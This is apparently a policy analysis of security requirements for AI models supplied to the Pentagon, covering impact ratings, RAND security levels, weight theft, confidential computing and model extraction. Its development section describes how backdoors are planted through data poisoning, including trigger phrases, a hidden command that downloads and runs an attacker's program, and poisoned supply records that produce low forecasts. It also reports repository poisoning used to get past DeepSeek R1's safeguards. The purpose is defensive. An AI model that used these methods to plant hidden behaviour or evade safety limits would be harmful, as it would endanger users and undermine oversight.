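NIST rates the whole system by the "high-water mark", the highest rating that any information on the system has for each property. The plant's system therefore starts at low for confidentiality and high for integrity and availability. A whole system can't be rated "not applicable", since every system has passwords or other internal details to protect. In the example, the managers raise confidentiality to moderate for that reason.

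A companion standard, FIPS 200, then takes the highest of the three ratings as the level for the whole system, as Clayton State University's short guide *FIPS 199* explains. A system rated low, moderate and low therefore counts as moderate. That level determines which SP 800-53 baseline the agency starts from. The moderate baseline has roughly 290 controls and enhancements, and the high baseline about 370.

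Applied to the adapted open model, the method might give these ratings:

| Component | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public base weights | Not applicable | High | Low |
| Fine-tuned weights | Moderate | High | Moderate |
| Repair manuals and maintenance logs | Moderate | High | Low |
| Evaluation software | Moderate | High | Low |
| Whole system, by the high-water mark | Moderate | High | Moderate |

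Integrity is rated high throughout because a wrong repair instruction could bring down an aircraft. The moderate confidentiality ratings come mainly from the manuals and logs, since federal rules set moderate as the minimum for controlled unclassified information. Availability is rated low for the base weights because the contractor can download them again.

Under the overall high-water mark, the adapted open model is a high-impact system, so the contractor would have to restrict who can read even the public base weights. If the rule-writer keeps the components separate, the contractor can limit secrecy to the parts that contain military information.

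How much of the model must be kept secret depends on how the contractor fine-tunes it. At two bytes per weight, the 70-billion-weight model takes up 140 gigabytes. If the contractor retrained all the weights, traces of the manuals could be anywhere in the file, so the whole file would have to be kept secret. The contractor could instead use low-rank adaptation, which leaves the base model unchanged and trains a small add-on. An add-on of 200 million weights would take up 0.4 gigabytes and contain everything the model had learned from the manuals.

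The server that answers mechanics' questions still has to load both files, so it needs the stricter protection. The high-water mark makes much more sense for a single machine, where one break-in can expose everything, than for a supply chain spread over several companies. NIST applies the rule to information "resident on the information system", so a rule-writer can achieve much of the tailoring Congress wanted by defining smaller systems. But each extra boundary creates another transfer that someone has to protect, so dividing a system too finely would defeat the purpose.

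The parts model's 2 million weights reveal little about the supply records, so they rate low for confidentiality, while the records themselves rate moderate. The model rates moderate for integrity if supply staff review its forecasts, but high if software orders parts automatically. The frontier model's weights rate high for both confidentiality and integrity.

FIPS 199 doesn't apply to classified information or national security systems, so it doesn't govern the frontier model's copy on the classified network. For that copy, agencies follow an instruction called CNSSI 1253, which keeps the three ratings separate when selecting controls. So the government already avoids a single overall rating for some of its most sensitive systems.

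### Naming the attacker

FIPS 199 ratings measure harm, and NIST tells agencies to combine them with information about threats and vulnerabilities. For AI, the most widely used description of threats is in RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which defines five classes of attack, called operational capacity categories (OC1 to OC5), and five matching security levels. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the definitions in full.

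| Level | Attacks it should stop | Approximate scale of the attack | Existing standards in RAND's benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts (OC1) | One person, several days, $1,000 | None of those used in defense contracting |
| SL2 | Opportunistic attacks by professionals (OC2) | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 | NIST's Secure Software Development Framework |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Ten experienced people, several months, $1 million | SP 800-171 and CMMC Level 3 |
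| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies (OC4) | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million | FedRAMP High, the strictest civilian rules for government cloud services |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | 1,000 specialists, years, $1 billion | Protection equivalent to that for Top Secret intelligence |

RAND interviewed 32 experts and identified 38 ways to steal model weights, from guessing passwords to armed break-ins. The experts rated how feasible each method was for each class of attacker, on a scale from 1 to 5. RAND then assigned each protective measure to the lowest security level (SL) where attackers had a realistic chance of using the method it guards against. Each level also includes the measures from the levels below it. At SL2, a company keeps weights only on servers and logs sensitive access. SL3 adds an insider threat program and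 requires authorized staff to use software that makes copying harder. SL4 adds hardware limits on how fast data can leave, and SL5 adds a completely isolated network.

The classes describe the effort behind an operation more than the identity of the attacker. A capable hacking group that makes a halfhearted attempt on a minor target falls into OC2. According to RAND, the most capable countries can each run over 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful at OC5. The rule-writer must therefore judge whether a hostile state would choose the parts model as one of the hundred or so targets on which it spends $10 million each. That seems unlikely in peacetime, but a state might well spend that much to ground aircraft shortly before a war.

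RAND deliberately left out data poisoning and other threats to integrity, and it sees no value in securing copies of a published model. Its scale therefore assigns no level to the base weights of the adapted open model, even though a tampered-with copy could endanger aircrews. The attacker classes still apply to tampering, since an attacker with a given budget and team can attempt either theft or tampering, but the lists of security measures don't. A rule-writer needs to set separate levels for theft and tampering, and to find the measures against tampering elsewhere.

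There is a precedent for splitting the levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who extended RAND's scale to a developer's methods, accept that a company might reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its methods at level 2. Methods are harder to protect at any given level because an engineer can describe a valuable training technique in conversation, whereas a frontier model's weights take up terabytes. The experts in that study worried most about human sources and rated some routes, including former employees and exposed passwords, as feasible even for amateurs.

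The higher levels are also less certain. RAND's experts largely agreed on the measures for SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others believed no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND says its lists are not a complete standard or a compliance regime. The rule-writer must therefore still specify controls, because a contract that required only "SL4" would leave the company and the Pentagon arguing over what that meant.

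### What thieves have taken so far

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025, but RAND counts one clear case, and arguably two, of an irreversible leak of a model that was among the best of its time. In 2023, someone posted Meta's LLaMA online after the company had shared it with researchers. In 2024, Mistral's chief executive confirmed a leak and blamed an employee of a customer with early access. In both cases the developer had already given the weights to outsiders, as the frontier model's developer does when it installs a copy for the Pentagon.

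Strong protection for model weights alone would not have stopped the best-documented theft from an AI company, which involved no weights. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. Ding had taken thousands of pages about the chips and software in the data centers where Google trains its models. He pasted the material into a notes application on his company laptop, saved it as PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account.

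Two incidents reported in October 2026 also left the weights untouched. Police arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The engineer has pleaded not guilty, and TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested* reported that the company saw no sign of access to model weights. eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* reported that the security startup Cathedral got into some of Anthropic's systems through third-party software in under 12 hours. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed customer details but no weights.

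These cases are a good argument for SL3, the first level that covers insiders. They are less useful for deciding whether a company needs SL4. The absence of public cases is weak evidence that states haven't stolen weights, because national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of never became public. A cautious rule-writer would plan for such attacks on the most valuable models but couldn't justify the same precaution for every AI contractor.

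### The SL5 Standard

In 2024, RAND judged that SL5 was "currently not possible". The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025, is trying to change that with security engineers from leading AI companies, government specialists and data center operators. Its first draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), is dated March 2026. The Task Force wants AI companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to activate SL5 within six months of deciding to. The draft therefore concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as special buildings and more secure chips.

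The draft is an overlay on SP 800-53. For each control, it reproduces NIST's text, fills in some of the blanks and adds guidance. Later versions are to build on Impact Level 6, the Pentagon's rules for classified data in the cloud. The draft is broader than RAND's report because it covers integrity and availability as well as secrecy, and protects research, software, and the data going into and out of models as well as the weights.

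Under the draft, a company would develop and run its most sensitive models on a network with no outside connection. Within that network, "weight enclaves" would hold the model weights and run only code that the company has tested and cryptographically signed. A physical limit on outgoing bandwidth would slow a thief who got past every other defense. Copying out a two-terabyte model would take 23 days at one megabyte per second, compared with 33 minutes at one gigabyte per second, which would give the company much more time to notice.

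The buildings follow the government's construction rules for rooms where people handle sensitive intelligence, with shielding against electromagnetic leaks and double-door entrances that let in only authorized people. Anyone entering without an escort needs the highest of five private clearance levels, and two authorized people must always be present. The chips must protect the weights even if an attacker controls the rest of the computer. Incoming data stays in quarantine until the company has screened it for poisoning and other hostile content.

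Several of these requirements are beyond current technology or a private company's powers. Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend partly on the host computer's processor to isolate memory, and commercial chipmakers don't design for physical attacks. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available screening can't reliably detect hostile data from a sophisticated attacker. They are also unsure whether encrypted long-distance links can withstand state attackers. If the links can't, companies would have to carry large amounts of data between enclaves on encrypted drives, which could make it infeasible to train one model across several sites.

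Private vetting may not be enough to stop a foreign intelligence service from placing someone inside a company, so Thiergart and colleagues suggest companies may need classified contracts or new legal authority. The Pentagon is well placed to help because it already sponsors security clearances for contractors that do classified work.

The draft is mainly meant for laboratories close to automating AI research, whose models a thief could use to build still better ones. These laboratories are a narrower group than the Pentagon's suppliers of frontier models. A rule requiring SL5 from all those suppliers today would be impossible to meet and would go beyond the draft's main purpose.

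### What companies have achieved and what Europe expects

No independent auditor appears to have published a rating of any AI company on RAND's scale, so the public evidence is mostly the companies' own statements. In May 2025, Anthropic activated a security standard meant to stop most criminal groups and ordinary insiders, but not sophisticated insiders or the most capable state attackers. That target is close to SL3. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) recommends security in line with RAND's levels, from SL2 for models that could help people build weapons of mass destruction to SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research. Neither company has shown publicly that its security would stop the attackers these goals cover.

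Companies' written commitments are also loose. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 companies' policies against 65 criteria from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%; the median was 18%. The criteria cover much more than security, and the scores reflect written promises, so a low score doesn't prove that a company's weights are easy to steal. But many policies say that a company "may consider" an action or will do it "as appropriate", and a contracting officer couldn't enforce such wording. The Pentagon would need its own evidence before crediting a supplier with a security level.

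Companies can use the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories with systemic-risk models must set a security goal that names the attackers they intend to stop. These must include insiders, outsiders not working for a state, and any other attackers the company expects, including states. An earlier draft named SL3 explicitly. The final text is more flexible, but its minimum is still roughly SL3. Section 1513 sets a higher standard for its strictest tier, since protection "similar" to that of national security systems implies defense against foreign intelligence services. A supplier that meets the Code's minimum might therefore fall well short of what the Pentagon needs.

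### How quickly secrecy loses value

The Code exempts a model from its security commitment if a more capable model is available for anyone to download, because few thieves would bother to steal a model worse than one they can get for free. The same reasoning affects how long the Pentagon should pay for secrecy.

Open-weight models are now close behind closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Raschka calculated that on December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, trailed the best publicly available closed models by about three months. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, trailed them by about six months. The gap depends on the task, and in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026), Epoch AI found a longer one in cybersecurity, which particularly interests hostile states.

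Suppose the Pentagon uses the frontier model for 18 months after its public release. If open models catch up in three months, a stolen copy of the model would have better general abilities than free models for only a sixth of that time. If they take six and a half months, it would have that advantage for a little over a third of the time.

The weights still have value to a thief after that point. Models with similar average scores can differ greatly on specific tasks, and anything a model learned from classified data stays secret as long as the data does. A thief can also use stolen weights to search for inputs that make the model fail, then try those inputs on the Pentagon's copy. The estimates also compare only released models. A company holds a new model's weights for some time before release, so a thief who steals them during that period gains a longer lead.

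Secrecy requirements should therefore have a review date, after which the Pentagon could relax them for weights that no longer offer an advantage. Requirements against tampering should last as long as the system is in use, since an altered model does the same damage even when its abilities have become common. The shrinking gap also weakens the case for building an SL5 facility to protect a single model, because construction takes years and the model's lead lasts months. The case is much stronger for a company that will use the facility to protect each new model before release.

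### From a level to a list of controls

Once the rule-writer knows the harm and the attacker, they can use NIST's tailoring process to choose controls. They start with the SP 800-53 baseline that matches the system's overall rating. They then remove controls that don't apply, such as rules for wireless networks at a site that has none, a step called scoping.

Many controls also have blanks, called parameters, for the organization to fill in. For example, one control requires double-door entrances at locations the organization chooses, and Thiergart and colleagues specify every entry and exit point of the protected zone. These choices can matter as much as the choice of control, because a rule to review access logs does little if the reviews are a year apart.

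An organization that can't use a control can substitute a compensating control that gives comparable protection. The parts contractor, with 40 employees, may not have enough specialists for one person to train the model and another to approve changes. It could pay an outside reviewer to approve the changes instead. Finally, the organization adds controls for threats that the baseline doesn't cover, such as data poisoning.

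The Pentagon should record its reason for each of these decisions, because it may have to defend them under the "narrowly tailored" clause. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman et al., 2025) similarly advises developers to record which safeguards they considered and why they chose the ones they did.

With an overlay, organizations don't each have to repeat this work for a common kind of system. NIST began an overlay project for AI in 2025 and renamed it in October 2026, after an executive order required agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* lists five planned uses. The overlay for predictive AI would suit the parts model, the one for adapting generative AI would suit the adapted open model, and the one for developers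 would suit the company behind the frontier model. The other two cover AI agents working alone or in groups.

The project is behind its original schedule. NIST had aimed to issue a first public draft early in fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. By October 20, 2026, it had posted only a concept paper and an annotated outline of the overlay for predictive AI, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026). Congress told the Pentagon to draw on NIST's documents as far as feasible, but the most useful ones for AI aren't finished yet.

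NIST is also preparing a broader guide, the *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), and released a preliminary draft on December 16, 2025. The profile describes results that an organization should achieve and leaves the choice of controls more open than an overlay would. Of its three focus areas, "Secure" is the most relevant here. Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* explains that this area covers the security problems that arise when organizations bring AI systems into their operations. NIST planned to release a fuller public draft in 2026 but does not appear to have done so by early December.

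RAND's security levels include some government standards, but each standard covers only part of its level. The SL3 benchmark includes SP 800-171 and CMMC Level 3, which takes its 24 additional requirements from SP 800-172, NIST's supplement for information that the most capable attackers want. SL4 includes FedRAMP High, which builds on the high baseline of SP 800-53. A company that passes a CMMC Level 3 assessment has met part of SL3, but it may still let too many employees copy the weights. Thiergart and colleagues plan a detailed mapping from Impact Level 6 to SL5, but no one appears to have published an equally detailed one for the lower levels.

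These links are even weaker for tampering. NIST tailored SP 800-171 from the moderate baseline of SP 800-53 and dropped controls that weren't directly related to confidentiality. The standard offers some protection against tampering, since someone who can't get into a system can't easily alter it. But the parts contractor could satisfy all 110 requirements and still have no way to notice that someone had changed its model. To protect integrity, the rule-writer has to go back to the full SP 800-53 catalogue.

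### Levels for the three systems

The parts model needs protection against insiders who might alter it, but the full SL3 benchmark includes expert attack teams and many other measures that a $3 million contract couldn't support. The contractor should therefore meet SL3 only for tampering, using a short list of integrity controls. For the adapted open model, the base weights and the part trained on military documents need different security levels.

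The frontier model is the hardest to match to a security level. The classified network already has strict protection, but the same weights are also stored in the company's commercial data centers. SL4 is a reasonable target for those data centers, although there is no public evidence that any company has reached it. The Pentagon could accept SL3 for a limited time and set a deadline for SL4. It could reserve SL5 preparations for companies close to automating AI research.

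| System or component | Level against theft | Level against tampering | Starting point for controls | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts model | SL2 | SL3 | SP 800-171, plus selected integrity controls from SP 800-53 | The weights are cheap to reproduce and reveal little, but altered forecasts could ground aircraft, and SL2 doesn't cover insiders. |
| Adapted open model, public base weights | None | SL3 | Integrity controls from SP 800-53 | Anyone can download the weights, but a doctored copy could give mechanics dangerous instructions. |
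| Adapted open model, fine-tuned part | SL3 | SL3 | SP 800-171, plus integrity controls from SP 800-53 | It may reproduce passages from controlled manuals, and insiders at both the contractor and the cloud company may be able to reach it. |
| Frontier model | SL4, with a review date | SL4 for as long as it is in use | FedRAMP High at commercial sites; national security system rules on the classified network | Foreign states have strong reasons to steal or alter it. Its secrecy loses value as open models catch up, and SL5 isn't yet achievable. |

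## Setting requirements for development and deployment

While a company trains a model, the training software updates the weights many thousands of times, engineers restart failed runs, and dozens of people may have good reasons to alter the data or code. The company can't forbid changes at this stage, so it has to control who makes them and what goes into the model. Once it releases the model, the weights should stay the same until the next approved update. Software can then detect tampering by computing a hash of the weights file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one weight, and comparing it with the hash from the release.

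The risks to secrecy also differ between development and deployment. During development, insiders may have access to the weights, the training data and the company's methods together. A deployed model can run without its training data, but its weights must be loaded into a computer's memory, and outsiders may send it thousands of questions a day. These differences justify separate requirements for the company that trains a model and the company that runs it.

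Some systems keep learning after they are deployed. DoD (2025) warns in its *AI Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* that the point at which a model stops learning affects how attackers can reach it. If the parts model retrained itself every night on new supply records, someone could still poison it years after delivery, so the contractor would have to keep its development controls for as long as the Pentagon used the model.

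### Threats, controls and evidence in development

| Step | Main threats | Controls | Evidence an assessor could request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Poisoned data | Approved sources, records of origin, filters | Source and date of each item in a random sample; filter logs |
| Training | Insiders, compromised software or chips, theft of methods | Separate training environment, two-person approval of changes, access limited by project | Access lists, approval records, lists of software components, build logs |
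| Fine-tuning | A doctored base model, poisoned examples, leakage of sensitive data | Hash check of the base, tests on the final mixture of data, secrecy rules that follow the data | Hash comparison, dataset versions, test results |
| Evaluation | Hidden behavior that tests miss, a swap after testing | Secret tests, independent testers, hash of the tested model | Test reports that include the hash of the delivered file |

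### How little poisoned data an attacker needs

A backdoor is a hidden behavior that appears only when the model's input contains a certain trigger. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data to plant one, which would make large models very hard to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 language models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, mixing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document began with normal text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish.

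Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger when their training data included 250 poisoned documents, but 100 weren't enough. For the largest model, the 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens out of 260 billion, or 0.00016% of the training text. When the researchers fine-tuned a finished model to obey harmful requests after a trigger, success again depended mostly on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data.

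In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in models that carry out computer commands for a user. This is more dangerous than a backdoor that produces gibberish, which is easy to notice. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. Many of the poisoned documents looked like routine technical notes and stated that file paths containing a certain company's name called for a command that downloads and runs a program from the attacker's website. The researchers then used only clean data to turn the models into working assistants.

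The backdoor survived. Given 32 tries at each test request containing such a path, the largest model issued the malicious command at least once for 92.7% of the requests, and the two smaller models did so for 51.9% and 13.1%. None of the models issued the command on a standard set of ordinary requests. The poisoned models also did as well as clean ones on general ability tests. At the largest size, the poisoned model averaged 58.5% and the clean one 58.3%.

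A share of 0.1% is 100 million tokens, which is a lot of text to slip into a training set. But the attack still worked occasionally at 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens, close to the amount Souly and colleagues used. The models in both experiments are far smaller than the frontier model, so the exact figures may not apply to it. Still, the larger models in each experiment were no safer than the smaller ones.

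Poisoning also works on forecasting models. *The Target Betrays the Trigger* (2026) describes the attack with the equation Y = Y₀ + TΔ. Y₀ is the true continuation of a series of numbers, Δ is the error the attacker wants, and T is 1 if the recent history ends with the trigger and 0 otherwise. The model trains on Y, so it learns to forecast normally unless the history ends with the trigger.

An insider could edit the parts model's supply records so that orders of 3, 9 and 3 fuel pumps in successive weeks always come before a slump in demand. Anyone able to place orders could later repeat that pattern to trigger a low forecast. If a base needed 40 pumps and the pattern shifted the forecast by Δ = −30, the model would forecast 10. *Mind the Intention* (2026) goes further and designs an attack on electricity networks in which the attacker chooses false forecasts for the harm they do to later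 decisions. A model attacked this way could have excellent average accuracy and still fail on the few forecasts that matter most.

### Filters, records and audits

Companies can filter training data for poison, but filters miss some of it. *TraceGuard* (2026) reports a test of one filter against 19 attacks on models that handle images and text. Filtering cut the measure of attack success to 1% or less for 13 attacks and to 10% or less for 17, but it stayed above 10% for the other two. Removing data can also lower the model's ordinary performance. Against one attack, the filter lowered it by 14 points, and a rival filter lowered it by 37.

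An assessor can test a poisoned dataset, correctly find that it has no effect on its own, and still approve a dangerous model, because the poison may work only when mixed with clean data. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and a second copy of the model trained on them alone never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 clean lists written for other users to the training data, the model answered in German only if a prompt mentioned Michael, and did so 72% of the time.

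They suggest that the clean lists supplied a contrast. When every example includes both Michael and a list of numbers, the model can't learn which of the two goes with German. Once it also sees lists without Michael, it links German to the name. A contractor could therefore test a new batch of maintenance logs separately, find nothing wrong, and create a backdoor by adding it to a large clean collection. The Pentagon should ask for tests of the model trained on the final mixture as well as checks of each dataset.

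If other safeguards fail, records of where training data came from let a developer check whether it used a source later found to be poisoned. *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a standard from the European standards body ETSI, accepts that developers will probably discover poisoned data only after training, "if at all". It requires them to document how they obtained public data, and recommends recording at least the source and the time of collection. Data poisoning has already happened outside the laboratory. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes how a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories in 2025. DeepSeek's R1 model was trained on that text, which later let users get around the model's safety limits.

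### Controls on training, fine-tuning and evaluation

An insider can compromise a model by altering the learning process or the model itself. DoD calls this "logic corruption" and distinguishes it from adding false data or changing existing data. An audit of the training data wouldn't detect logic corruption, so a second person should approve changes to the training code as well as the data. Software from outside suppliers needs a list of components so that the company can check whether any has a known flaw. Chips need records of who made and handled them.

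Theft of methods calls for different controls. A company can limit each team's access to the experiments it needs, and cancel employees' access the day they leave. An assessor could compare the dates employees left with the dates their accounts closed. Neither control stops a departing engineer from describing a technique to a new employer, so the Pentagon shouldn't expect the same assurance for methods as for weights.

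An assessment should also report the easiest remaining attack as well as the total risk, because good average scores can mislead assessors. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, Huang, Halak and Kang (2026) scored controls from 0 to 3 using build logs, scan reports and similar records from five open-source AI projects. They recalculated the risks as if each project had perfected a selected group of controls. For one project, KServe, the total risk index fell from 198 to 184, but the worst individual risk stayed the same because the controls against it were still missing.

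Fine-tuning starts with the base model. ETSI requires developers to publish hashes of the components they share, and requires anyone who plans to use a released model to rerun its evaluations. For the adapted open model, a matching hash would prove that the contractor has the file the maker released, but not that the maker's training data was clean, which is why the repeat evaluations matter.

Fine-tuning can also make a public model sensitive. *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025), a framework from the nonprofit research organization MITRE, advises that if a model changes after exposure to sensitive information, its owner must assume the information is now in the model. If the model only reads a document to answer a question and its weights don't change, the weights can't leak that document later. The contractor could therefore have the model look up the most sensitive manuals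 when needed instead of training on them, though it would still have to protect the manuals and the answers.

Evaluation is the weakest step. The poisoned models in the experiment by Hu and colleagues would have passed an ordinary test of their abilities. Testers can also search for triggers or examine the weights for suspicious patterns, but Banerjee and Aarne judge that these and the other main approaches to protecting AI integrity are all seriously underdeveloped. The Pentagon would gain little assurance by requiring a supplier to certify that a model had no backdoor. It would learn more from the records of how the company built the model.

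Running a model on a network with no outside connection can limit the harm a backdoor could do. The malicious command in one backdoor experiment downloads a program from the internet, so it would fail on such a network. A different backdoor could delete local files instead, so the model also needs narrow permissions.

### Three ways to run the model

| | Supplier's own service | Commercial cloud | Isolated government network |
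|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the weights | The supplier | The cloud company's computers, with the contractor or the cloud company holding the keys | The government, while the supplier keeps its original |
| Who can change the model | The supplier | The contractor, and perhaps the cloud company's administrators | Government administrators and cleared supplier staff |
| Who can send questions | All the supplier's customers, unless the service is separate | People with an account on the system | Cleared users |
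| Main weakness | The Pentagon depends on the supplier's honesty and care | Insiders at two companies | Slow repairs, and another copy of valuable weights |

Using the model through the supplier's own service requires the fewest copies of the weights, but it sends the Pentagon's questions outside the Pentagon's network. The supplier could also replace the model without users noticing, so the Pentagon could require a fixed version and advance notice of changes. ETSI recommends that developers treat a major update as a new model, run new security tests on it, and let operators try it before it goes live.

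In a commercial cloud, the contract has to divide the security work. The cloud company protects the buildings and machines, while the contractor decides who may alter the model. Under the DoD guide, a cloud service with only FedRAMP, the ordinary civilian authorization, may hold public information. Controlled unclassified information needs additional Pentagon controls and an Impact Level 4 rating. The cloud holding the adapted open model would need at least Impact Level 4 because of the repair manuals.

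An isolated network keeps out most outside attackers, but the supplier can't monitor its model there or repair it quickly. The supplier must also trust the Pentagon's administrators with the model, one of its most valuable files. Contract rules under Section 1513 bind companies, so the Pentagon would have to control its own staff through the policy that Section 1512 requires.

In all of these arrangements, DoD requires an "authorization to operate" for the computers and network that host the model, but not for the model itself. The model needs a separate security assessment, which goes into the host system's file. Adding a new model to an approved system usually doesn't require a new authorization, although the responsible official can demand one. This is convenient for the frontier model, which its supplier may update several times a year, but the approval is reliable only if each new version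 is assessed well.

### What confidential computing protects

A computer normally has to decrypt a model's weights to use them, so someone with full control of the computer may be able to copy them from memory. Confidential computing reduces this risk by running the model in a part of the hardware that the computer's administrators can't read.

The server starts the protected area and loads the approved software. The chip then computes a fingerprint of the software and signs it with a key built into the hardware. The owner of the weights checks the signature and fingerprint, and releases the decryption key only if both are correct. The weights are readable inside the protected area, while an administrator outside it sees encrypted data.

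For the adapted open model, confidential computing would let the contractor use a cloud without giving the cloud company's staff readable copies of the fine-tuned weights. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 specialists and leaders from industry, government and civil society. The group ranked confidential computing fourth in importance among areas for improving AI security, and a tamper-proof module for storing weights eighth. These rankings show where the experts want more work and are not evidence that today's products are strong enough.

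The main known limit of confidential computing is physical access. In October 2025, academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which uses a device costing less than $1,000 to read the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. They extracted secret keys from protected environments made by Intel and AMD. Confidential computing is therefore better at stopping a remote administrator than a technician who can open the machine. A data center that relies on it still needs guards, locked equipment and two-person rules.

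Confidential computing doesn't protect against mistakes in the approved software, which can read the weights and might leak them. A backdoored model would still load normally, because the check only confirms that the files are the expected ones. Confidential computing also doesn't stop people from learning from the model's answers.

### Copying a model through its answers

An outsider can use distillation to copy a model without its owner's consent, by training another model on the original's answers. Sotiropoulos, in *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, calls this attack model extraction and notes that it can produce an approximate copy of a private model. The attacker doesn't get the weights, and the copy usually lacks some of the original's abilities, but it may be good enough that the attacker has much less reason to steal the original.

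Suppose someone needs a million answers from the frontier model to copy it. The 150 analysts on the classified network, each asking 50 questions a day, would take 133 days to collect them, and someone would then have to smuggle them out. On the company's public service, 2,000 false accounts each asking 100 questions a day would take five days. Strict limits on the analysts would therefore slow their work and hardly affect copying. Controls on the public service would be more useful, although the company could object that its contract with the Pentagon doesn't cover that service.

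ETSI requires developers who offer outside access to a model to limit attempts to copy it through its answers, for example by capping how fast a customer can send questions. A cap on each account isn't enough if the copier can open more accounts, so the developer also needs to check identities and look for groups of accounts that ask similar questions. Even then, a patient copier can stay below the limits. The Pentagon could reasonably require a developer to detect and slow large-scale copying, but not to prevent it.

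Copying matters less for the other two systems. The adapted open model is built on a base that anyone can download, so its operator should worry more about answers that repeat passages from the controlled manuals. A rival that collected enough of the parts model's forecasts could imitate it, but would gain little.

### How existing guides divide the duties

The Pentagon can draw on three existing documents for most of these requirements: its own guide, SAFE-AI, and the ETSI standard, which grew out of a voluntary British code of practice. They organize the requirements differently.

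| | DoD guide | SAFE-AI | ETSI standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stages | Design and development, deployment and use, monitoring, decommissioning | No lifecycle of its own; adds to NIST's steps for preparing, selecting controls and assessing | Design, development, deployment, maintenance, end of life |
| Parts of the system | Infrastructure and model | Environment, platform, model and data | No fixed division |
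| Roles | Teams within a project, such as data engineers, security staff and lawyers | Mainly security specialists and assessors | Developers, system operators and data custodians |
| Main use | Choosing controls for Pentagon systems | Choosing controls by threat and questioning staff about them | Assigning duties across a supply chain |

All of them treat training data as something to protect and call for secure supply chains. They differ on monitoring after deployment. The Pentagon requires it unless an official documents a reason to accept the risk, while ETSI requires operators to keep logs but only recommends that they analyze them. None of them specifies how capable an attacker a supplier must withstand, so the rule-writer still has to add security levels. ETSI, for instance, asks for "proportionate protections" if weights may be confidential, which a contractor and the Pentagon could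 interpret very differently.

ETSI's roles are the easiest to put into a contract because they describe what an organization does with the system. The parts contractor is a developer, and is also a system operator if it hosts the model. The Pentagon's guide is more useful for choosing controls. It lists numbered controls for each stage and marks whether each applies to the infrastructure, the model or both. A clause could assign a duty by ETSI role and name the Pentagon control that satisfies it.

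One sentence in the DoD guide conflicts with tailoring because it requires Pentagon organizations to hold suppliers "to the same security standards" as the organization that uses the AI system. Read literally, this would make a 40-person contractor meet the standards of a large military office. Section 1513 should prevail because it is a statute, but the Pentagon can reconcile the two by requiring equal protection for the same data and letting companies use different controls to achieve it.

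The guides also differ in how they help someone check compliance. Kressel and colleagues give assessors interview questions and model answers. Sotiropoulos gives examples for several kinds of organization, from a small shop with a chatbot to a large model developer, but leaves verification to standards bodies and auditors. ETSI has a separate document on assessing whether systems conform to its standard.

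The European standard is the newest of these guides. ETSI (2026) announced it in January 2026 as a successor to an April 2025 specification, and national standards bodies had until September 30, 2026 to adopt it and withdraw conflicting standards. The Pentagon still lists version 2 of its guide, dated July 14, 2025, in its online policy library and does not appear to have replaced it.

In September 2025, however, the Department of War (2025) announced a Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct with continuous monitoring. Pomerleau reports in *DoD issues replacement for risk management framework* that the construct is meant to replace the approval process the guide relies on. The guide's lists of threats and controls should remain useful, but rule-writers shouldn't tie contracts to its approval steps.

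### Requirements for the parts model and the frontier model

| | Parts model | Frontier model | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Development:** data | Log every edit to the supply records and look for unusual order patterns | Record the source of public data, filter it, and test the final mixture | One dataset comes from a known government source, the other largely from strangers |
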